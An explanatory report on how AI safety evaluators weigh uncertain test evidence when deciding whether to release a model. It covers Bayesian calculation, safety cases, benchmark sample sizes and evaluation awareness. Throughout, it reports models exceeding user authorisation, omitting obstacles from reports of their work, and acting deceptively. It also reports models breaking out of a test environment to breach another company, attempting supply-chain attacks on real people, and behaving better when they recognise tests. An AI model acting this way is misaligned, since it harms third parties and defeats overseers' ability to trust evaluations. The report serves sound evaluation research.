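# How AI safety evaluators should combine uncertain evidence when deciding on release

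## What a release decision is and what evidence it rests on

Companies that build advanced AI models test each new model before releasing it to the public. Testers look for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and bad conduct by the model itself. Their results are always incomplete and often conflict, but someone must still use them to make a release decision, which is the choice to release the model, release it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it.

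On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said it did not keep closely enough to what users had authorised and did not report well enough on the work it had done. The model also behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

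GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models on what Jain called laziness, the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off here. A model that keeps going despite obstacles is also more likely to go beyond its instructions. The model was better in one respect but worse in others, and OpenAI judged it not good enough overall.

Jain did not say in numbers how high the bar was. About seven weeks later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary of the tests. On most measures of conduct the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A similar fault had counted against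 GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder this time, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to accept it. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't know where the bar stood in September or whether it had moved by November.

One remedy would be to express the bar for release as a probability. Another view is that no number could be adequate, and that experienced people should judge the evidence as a whole. Choosing between them requires knowing roughly who makes release decisions and what evidence they have.

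### Who evaluates, who decides and what they can choose

In this report, an evaluator is anyone who weighs safety evidence for a release decision. Many work for the developer. Others work for outside organisations such as SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, or for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

The people who weigh the evidence often do not make the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse that decision. Governments have mostly stayed out of release decisions. A US government centre tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wide release in July 2026, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol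 Model Within ChatGPT 5.6*. The exception came a few weeks earlier, when the US Department of Commerce used export controls to force two models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic out of service for nearly three weeks.

A developer has many options between full release and refusal. It can limit who gets access. For example, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners that the government had vetted, then opened it to everyone about two weeks later. A developer can also give different users different versions. At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to offer a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, but only to a group it had approved separately. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more tests, or recommend extra safeguards or different conditions of release. Delay is also useful because evaluators can use the time to gather evidence that might change the decision.

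### The kinds of evidence

Capability benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that measure what a model can do. For instance, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second version from 20 flaws made public more recently.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand and follow up on promising leads. They can find dangers that a fixed list of tasks would miss, but what they find depends on their skill and the time they have.

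Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people, typically by comparing those who have the model with those who have only other tools. For example, OpenAI's policy on biological weapons depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given them.

Alignment tests examine whether the model does what its developers and users intend when it acts on its own. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, includes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack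 a software supply chain without authorisation. Both findings can be true because the tests put the model in different situations, but an evaluator still has to decide how much each should count.

Researchers can also inspect the numerical activity inside a model while it works. OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, a list of the company's recent research projects, includes monitors that use this activity to detect and interrupt rule-breaking as it happens.

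Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections withstand attacks. In one of OpenAI's tests, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model would read during a user's task. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Rates like these overstate how well a defence works if attackers can try repeatedly. In a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help, OpenAI therefore counted a success only when the model resisted every attempt in a series.

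Finally, evaluators can draw on experience from earlier deployment, including user reports, monitoring logs and accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing, and its staff's use of GPT-6 Astra shaped the safeguards for the public version.

Much of this evidence is harder to interpret because models increasingly show evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

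### Turning evidence into a probability

Probability theory offers a standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives it in this form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that a model is unsafe before the evaluator considers a given piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is safe. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which convert into the posterior probability, the probability that the model is unsafe given the evidence.

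Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. In a test, the model makes a mistake and hides it. The evaluator thinks an unsafe model would do this 60% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 6. The posterior odds are 6 to 9, and the posterior probability is 40%.

If the model had admitted the mistake, the likelihood ratio would have been 40% divided by 90%, or about 0.44, and the posterior probability would have fallen to just under 5%, which is still not near zero. The bad result raises the probability a good deal, but the model is still more likely safe than not.

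These numbers are degrees of belief, because nobody can release the same new model a thousand times and count the disasters. Most scholars who apply probability to trials interpret their numbers the same way, since nobody can rerun a crime. A degree of belief can still be based on evidence, including observed frequencies where they exist.

The calculation also needs a definition of "unsafe", and developers use more than one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An evaluator who switched from one definition to the other would have to redo the calculation, even with the same test results.

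### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to explain why a model is safe enough to release, which a list of test results does not do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a very similar definition and adds that the argument must be defensible. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

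Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what "safe enough" means. The evidence consists of test results and other findings, and the arguments connect it to the objectives. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who will have access and which safeguards will be running. Usually the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and the reviewed version goes to the decision-maker. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

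A safety case can include probabilities, but it doesn't have to. In an illustrative example, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This threshold limits how dangerous the system may be, but it doesn't specify how sure an evaluator must be that the system stays below it. A safety case can have a precise objective and still leave the required confidence to the reader's judgement.

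### Calculating or judging

Someone who favours calculation would settle that matter with a release threshold, the highest posterior probability of being unsafe at which release is still allowed. With a threshold of 5%, the model in the example above could be released if it admitted its mistake but not if it hid it. This approach is attractive because it is transparent. Evaluators have to state how much each result counts, critics can challenge a particular number, and a company that quietly relaxed its standard between models would leave evidence of the change. The threshold can also reflect what is at stake, since its proper level depends on the harm of a bad release relative to that of a needless delay.

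This calculation depends on numbers that can be hard to justify. If the evaluator had started with a 20% chance that the model was unsafe, the same admission would have left a posterior probability of 10%, twice the threshold. A new kind of model may have no record to help the evaluator choose between 10% and 20%, and a precise result can hide how much of it was guesswork. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, which they attribute to the pace of technological change.

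The alternative is holistic judgement, in which evaluators reach a verdict on the evidence as a whole without calculating a probability and comparing it with a fixed number. In both of OpenAI's frameworks, a finding that a model has reached a given level of capability reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including, for example, information about how sound the test methods were. This approach helps when a reviewer has good reason to distrust a test but no good way to express that distrust as a likelihood ratio. It can also take in considerations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Its weakness, as GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor illustrate, is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change in the verdict reflects new evidence or a different standard.

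Few people hold either view in its pure form. An evaluator can calculate a rough probability and treat it as one consideration among several, and even a strict formula depends on human judgement for its inputs. The disagreement is over whether to follow the formula or the evaluator's overall judgement when the two conflict.

### Release thresholds and capability thresholds

Most of the thresholds that AI companies publish are capability thresholds rather than release thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or further review. OpenAI has two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas of risk. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

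A capability threshold does not measure how likely a model is to be unsafe. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, with stronger protections. A few weeks later, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons unrelated to a capability level. Jain's complaint was about how the model behaved.

Evaluators therefore need another standard to decide whether a model that crosses a capability threshold can be released. For a model at the High level, OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it set no release threshold to define "sufficiently." For the Critical level, it called for a halt to development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. By August 2026, with GPT-6 Astra approaching that level, OpenAI was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite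 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Why juries are the natural comparison

Jurors face a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an invented murder trial in which DNA from the scene matches the defendant, one witness saw her run away, another heard her threaten the victim, and a friend testifies that he was with her all day. The jurors must combine different kinds of evidence, some of it contradictory, and reach a verdict without being certain. A legal standard of proof, such as proof beyond a reasonable doubt, sets how strong the evidence must be before they may accept a claim. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short.

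A release decision differs from a jury's verdict in that an evaluator has to predict how a system will behave among millions of users, while a jury decides what happened in the past. An evaluator can also ask for another month of testing or approve a release on a trial basis, and jurors have no similar options. Unlike a criminal court, which presumes innocence, a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

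The comparison is worth pursuing because legal scholars have argued for more than half a century about whether verdicts should rest on numbers. In 1968 John Kaplan used probability and decision theory to model how courts decide. Three years later Laurence Tribe attacked "trial by mathematics", and critics since then have objected that the probability of guilt is too hard to assess, that calculation dehumanises trials and that it misdescribes how people weigh evidence in court. The probabilists gained support in the following decades, partly because economic thinking spread in law, but they remain a minority among legal scholars.

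## How much a single test result can show

Suppose a tester sends a model 520 harmful requests and the model refuses every one. How much this result should lower the probability that the model is unsafe depends on how often an unsafe model would pass the same test.

### The value of a clean result

A model's harm rate is the share of test prompts to which it gives a harmful output. Let p_u be the harm rate of an unsafe model and p_s the harm rate of an acceptable one. An unsafe model answers any one prompt harmlessly with probability 1 − p_u. If the prompts are independent of each other, it answers all n of them harmlessly with probability (1 − p_u)^n. For an acceptable model, the probability is (1 − p_s)^n. Dividing the unsafe model's probability by the acceptable model's gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

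likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this formula to a test of 520 prompts, the size of the popular public benchmark AdvBench. With harm rates of 0.001 for an unsafe model and 0.0005 for an acceptable one, the likelihood ratio is 0.77. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence. An evaluator who started with a 10% chance that the model was unsafe would lower it to 7.9%.

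The same result, no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, is strong evidence of safety when the harm is more common. If the harm rate is 0.01 for an unsafe model and 0.005 for a safe one, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 10% to 0.8%. The unsafe model should produce about five harmful outputs, so seeing none would be surprising. With a harm rate of 0.001, it would produce none 59% of the time.

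Clean results are therefore weakest as evidence about the rarest harms, which include some of the worst. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds under a given testing budget. Suppose an evaluator can run 100,000 prompts, and an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one. If the unsafe model's rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Rates that low can still matter, because a model with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would give about 100 harmful answers if it received ten million requests of the relevant kind.

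Hardly anyone has measured the rates of particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so Kaur does not claim that any of them is that rare. Relabelling or averaging the same results can't raise the ceiling, but a stricter grader can if it also flags borderline answers and so finds more of them in an unsafe model.

### How harmful an acceptable model may be

Most of these figures are based on the assumption that an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one. Kaur chose that ratio because 50% is the reduction in harm that developers most often claim in their safety reports. The ratio is far too lenient for some dangers. Few people would accept a model that gave real help with a mass-casualty weapon half as often as an unsafe model did.

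If an acceptable model's harm rate is close to zero, it nearly always passes, and the likelihood ratio of a clean result is (1 − p_u)^n. The evaluator then needs about half as many prompts as in the half-rate case. The table gives the number of clean, independent prompts needed to cut the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of 10 or 100. The half-rate columns come from Kaur, and the others use the same formula with p_s set to zero.

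| Unsafe model's harm rate | Factor of 10, acceptable model at half that rate | Factor of 10, acceptable model near zero | Factor of 100, acceptable model at half that rate | Factor of 100, acceptable model near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 230 | 915 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 2,302 | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 23,025 | 92,097 | 46,050 |

The number of clean prompts needed rises steeply as the harm rates of acceptable and unsafe models get closer. If an acceptable model's harm rate were 0.009 and an unsafe model's 0.01, shifting the odds tenfold would take about 2,300 clean prompts instead of 458.

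How much a clean test result lowers the odds that a model is unsafe depends on how often acceptable models produce harmful outputs. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are enough to keep "false certification" below 5%, meaning that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 has less than a 5% chance of passing without a harmful output. If acceptable models never produce harmful outputs, a clean result on 299 prompts cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of about 20. If their harm rate is half that of unsafe models, it cuts the odds by a factor of only about 4.5.

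The rate assumed for an acceptable model matters even more when the model being tested produces one harmful output in 520 prompts. Under the half-rate assumption, with an unsafe rate of 0.001, the likelihood ratio is 1.54, so the result counts mildly against the model. With an unsafe rate of 0.01, the ratio is about 0.15, and the same result counts in the model's favor, because an unsafe model would have produced about five harmful outputs and an acceptable one between two and three. But if an acceptable model almost never produces such outputs, a single confirmed case is close to conclusive evidence that the model is unsafe. An evaluator has to decide what counts as acceptable before seeing the result, because otherwise they could defend almost any reading of it afterwards.

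### Upper bounds and tests for absence

A clean result also supports an upper bound on the harm rate, without any assumption about acceptable models. At 95% confidence, the bound is the harm rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of prompts. For zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. For zero in 2,100, the size of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined, it is 0.14%. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer.

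The 95% means that the method sets the bound too low in at most 5% of tests. It is not the probability that this model's harm rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on the prior odds. The bound is always worth reporting, but it does not rule out a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi build a formal test on similar reasoning. They use a one-sided test to decide whether a model's true success rate at a dangerous task is below a safety threshold, p_0. If the model never succeeds in n trials, the p-value is (1 − p_0)^n, which is the chance that a model exactly at the threshold would also never succeed. This equals Kaur's likelihood ratio when acceptable models never succeed at the task. For example, 299 trials without a success rule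 out a success rate of 1 in 100 at the 5% level.

The significance test and Kaur's measure differ when acceptable models sometimes produce harmful outputs. A model with a harm rate of 0.005 has only a 22% chance of completing 299 prompts without a harmful output, so a rule that allowed none would block most such models. To let 80% of them pass, an evaluator would need to run nearly 2,000 trials and allow about a dozen harmful outputs. This kind of test lets the evaluator fix both error rates in advance, which is useful to a regulator writing a general rule. However, its p-value is not a likelihood ratio, and an evaluator generally can't multiply it by the prior odds. Kaur's measure suits someone who wants a posterior probability for one model.

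Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential version, in which the evaluator checks the evidence as trials come in and stops once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. The stopping rule in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that such a test tracks the same ratio as Kaur's as long as every trial is clean. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005 and a 5% limit on wrongly clearing an unsafe model, the evaluator could stop after 595 clean trials. But stopping early can mean clearing fewer of the safer models. The same paper proves that, for a given maximum number of trials and a given chance of clearing a model at the unsafe rate, no procedure clears more of the safer models than counting the failures at the end.

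Testing for many capabilities raises the number of trials required again, because every test is another chance to clear a dangerous model by luck. One correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive divides the permitted error among the tests. With 20 capabilities and a total error of 5%, each capability would need 597 clean trials instead of 299. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too few trials to support the policy claims made alongside them.

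### Related prompts

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that prompts are independent, which rarely holds for benchmarks. Benchmark writers tend to produce many variations on a limited set of templates. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others, so each extra variation adds less evidence than an unrelated prompt would.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between responses within it. With 25 prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as roughly 153 independent ones. When comparing harm rates of 0.01 and 0.005, this correction moves the likelihood ratio for finding no harmful responses from about 0.07 to about 0.46, which is closer to 1 and therefore weaker evidence. Kaur cautions that putting the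 reduced number into the formula is only an approximation. A fuller model of the clustering would change the exact figure but would still weaken the result.

Published results often omit the information readers need to make this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 test prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. That is the count that matters for the release decision, because users receive individual responses. In a comment reproduced in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), Ted Sanders of OpenAI pointed out that even "sample size" is ambiguous when a test has three topics, 150 questions and ten attempts at each question.

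### Trying the test on a dangerous model

So far the harm rate of an unsafe model has been an assumption. Evaluators can estimate it better by running the test on a positive control, a model they already know to be dangerous in the relevant way. If the test usually misses the danger in that model, finding none in the new model is only weak evidence that the new model is safe.

Expert red-teaming has no fixed list of prompts, and Kaur treats a whole campaign as a single trial. If an expert tries a hundred approaches, each based on what the last one revealed, counting them as a hundred trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. But one good campaign can provide strong evidence. Suppose a certain kind of campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or about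 0.11. If the harm rate were 0.001 for unsafe models and 0.0005 for acceptable ones, a fixed benchmark would need around 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much evidence.

Now suppose that the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because the grader flags almost everything. Its success rate against unsafe models is unchanged, but a failure now has a likelihood ratio of only 0.67. Five failed campaigns of this kind would provide less evidence than one failed campaign of the earlier kind. If the two success rates were equal, a failure would provide no evidence. Evaluators therefore can't judge how informative a test is from its success rate against unsafe models alone.

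Asking a model directly can have the same weakness. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in a simulation of that case, with increasing evidence that the target was a real person. When asked directly, six of the models consistently said that an attack would harm someone. The seventh, Mythos 5, needed about four added pieces of evidence before it usually called the attack harmful and outside the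 exercise. Yet every model except Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in situations where it said that doing so would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it gave the same answer as five models that did, so an evaluator who relied on the answers could not have told it apart from them.

Developers build positive controls. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that Anthropic trains some models to be saboteurs or deceivers and then checks whether its monitoring catches them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such models to the mice with induced diseases that medical researchers use. According to Kaur, though, almost no laboratory publishes how often its tests catch these models. Even a published rate might overstate how well a test works, since a model trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that became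 dangerous by accident. The false-alarm rate, meaning how often a test would flag an acceptable model, is even harder to know. Evaluators who are unsure of it can assume it is high, which makes a clean result count for less.

### Prompts that differ from real use

Adding prompts to a test doesn't help if they don't represent the kind of use being evaluated. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. They may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

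A clean result supports an upper bound on the harm rate for prompts like those in the test. To conclude anything about the harm rate after release, an evaluator has to assume that the test prompts are related to the ones users will send. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that a random sample can establish how well a model does on average across a given range of tasks, whatever goes on inside the model. It also proves that, in general, no feasible amount of testing from the outside can establish that a model gets every task in a large family right, because all its errors could be in a small region that nobody sampled. For example, "This model rarely helps with weapons" is a claim about an average, while "No user will ever get it to help" is a claim about every case.

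In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to predict how a new model would behave after release by testing it on real conversations. They took conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, had the new model write a replacement and counted the bad replies. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half after release, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. Tests using prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were correct 54% of the time on the same categories.

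The method was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, a fault it predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to reduce. Replay is a good way to estimate how often everyday faults occur, but Williams and colleagues still consider deliberate stress tests crucial for dangers that rarely appear in ordinary conversations.

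### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A model may also fail a dangerous task because the testers didn't give it the right tools or instructions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a cybersecurity benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of software flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. Running thousands more trials with the original setup could have made the testers very sure of the 5% figure, but would not have shown what the model could do with better software.

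Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. The 0.57% in the earlier example is consistent with this because it limits the harm rate only for one set of prompts, tools and grading rules. It doesn't limit what someone with better tools could achieve.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that failing to find an ability is not strong evidence that the model lacks it. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule. If a procedure brings out an ability in nine out of ten models known to have it, its failure on a new model is real evidence that the ability is absent, provided the new model is similar to those. Barnett and Thiergart do accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse if evaluators are better than any attacker at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators may have advantages, such as access to a version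 of the model without safety training, but they would find it much harder to outdo a state's intelligence service, or a capable model that was acting on its own and hiding what it could do.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness makes a clean result harder to trust, because an unsafe model that recognises a test may behave well until the test ends. After the July incident, AISI's researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a tempting but forbidden target outside the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such a target in 60% of runs. Anthropic's later models did so less often, in 1% of runs for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

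The later models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement reflects better behaviour and how much reflects better recognition of tests.

More runs of the same test would not resolve this. Suppose an unsafe model has probability s of recognising the whole exercise and behaving well throughout, and acceptable models never fail. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then s + (1 − s)(1 − p_u)^n. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the ratio never falls below s. If s is 0.5, a 10% chance that the model is unsafe can fall no lower than 5.3%, however many runs are clean. Kaur makes a related argument using information theory. If everything a model does in a test follows from one strategy it adopts on recognising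 the test, extra observations can reveal no more than the strategy does.

Opus 5.5's perfect score comes from 300 runs, which would put its failure rate below about 1% if the runs were independent. But each scenario was run three times, and if only the 100 scenarios count as independent, the bound is about 3%. Neither figure applies to situations that the model would not recognise as tests.

GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but when it held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse where attacks are easier.

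There is direct evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour and adding thoughts about being tested reduced it. But the size of the effect seems to vary. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, mention another study that found at most small effects in models with openly available weights.

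Evaluators usually check a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's comparison of two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so an evaluator who counted only those would have concluded that awareness was falling.

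Donnelly and colleagues built a positive control by training a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, while leaving the recognition out of its reasoning. They tried three kinds of tools that read a model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted the symbol. The trained model relied on fairly obvious cues, so this should have been an easy case. For now, an evaluator who finds no sign of awareness has only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

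A model's awareness that it is being tested is a stronger reason to discount good behaviour than bad. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's simulated runs, against 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 89% of runs Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had believed that the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence. In the July incident Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, often on poor grounds, and OpenAI has found similar reasoning in 0.76% of its internal use of models. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks nothing is real could therefore do so after release.

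The best remedy would be a test that a model can't distinguish from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such tests as a research priority. OpenAI's replayed conversations come close, since models suspected they were being tested about as rarely as they do in real use. But ordinary conversations rarely touch on the most serious dangers, so evaluators still have to look for those with artificial tests, which models recognise more easily.

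## Combining several results into one probability

An evaluator usually has more than one result to go on. If the results are independent, the likelihood ratios can be multiplied together:

posterior odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio × …

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. A red-teaming campaign then fails to break the model, a result with a likelihood ratio of about 0.11, and an alignment test catches the model hiding a mistake, a result with a ratio of 6. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by both ratios gives odds of about 0.074, or a probability of 6.9%. The good result slightly outweighs the bad one, and their order makes no difference.

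Independence here means that, among unsafe models, passing one test does not make a model more likely to pass another, and that the same is true among safe models. Results will still tend to agree across all models taken together, because safe models pass more tests than unsafe ones, but this agreement does not make the calculation wrong.

Expert witnesses have misled courts by multiplying probabilities as if they were independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins, a couple accused of a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. A mathematician multiplied the supposed rates of six features, including a beard, a mustache and a yellow convertible, and got 1 in 12 million. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because men with beards often have mustaches too. In Britain, a paediatrician told the jury in Sally Clark's murder trial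 that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. That figure came from multiplying 1 in 8,543 by itself, which ignored the genes and surroundings that the two brothers shared. Clark's conviction was also overturned on appeal.

### Tests with a shared weakness

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The evaluator runs three tests. A safe model always passes, and an unsafe one passes any single test with probability 0.2. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model passes all three with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. Three passes therefore lower the odds to 0.25 × 0.008, or 0.002, which means the model has about a 0.2% chance of being unsafe.

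Suppose instead that an unsafe model has a 10% chance of recognising all three tests and behaving well in them. Otherwise, it passes each one by luck. To keep the pass rate for a single test at 0.2, the chance of a lucky pass must be 1 in 9, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The probability of passing all three is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 0.101. The posterior probability that the model is unsafe is about 2.5%, more than ten times as high as before. An evaluator with a release threshold of 1% would release the model in the first case and hold it back in the second, although each test on its own is equally informative in both.

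| Tests passed | Probability of being unsafe, independent tests | Probability of being unsafe, 10% chance of recognising all tests | Likelihood ratio of the latest pass, 10% chance of recognising all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | – |
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.91 |

When results depend on each other, the evaluator can still multiply the ratios if each one takes the earlier results into account. An unsafe model that has passed two tests has probably recognised them as tests, so it will probably pass the third as well, and that third pass is hardly evidence of safety.

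The verdict depends on the chance that an unsafe model recognises all three tests, which is very hard to measure. If that chance is 2%, three passes leave a 0.65% probability that the model is unsafe. If it is 5%, they leave 1.3%. The result crosses 1% when the chance of recognition is about 3.6%. Trying each test separately on models known to be unsafe would not help, because the pass rate for a single test is 0.2 whatever the chance of recognition. The evaluator has to run all three tests on the same unsafe models and count how many pass everything. With 50 such models, about five should pass everything if the chance of recognition is 10%, and probably none if the tests are independent. But if one training method produced all 50, they may be too similar to count as 50 independent samples.

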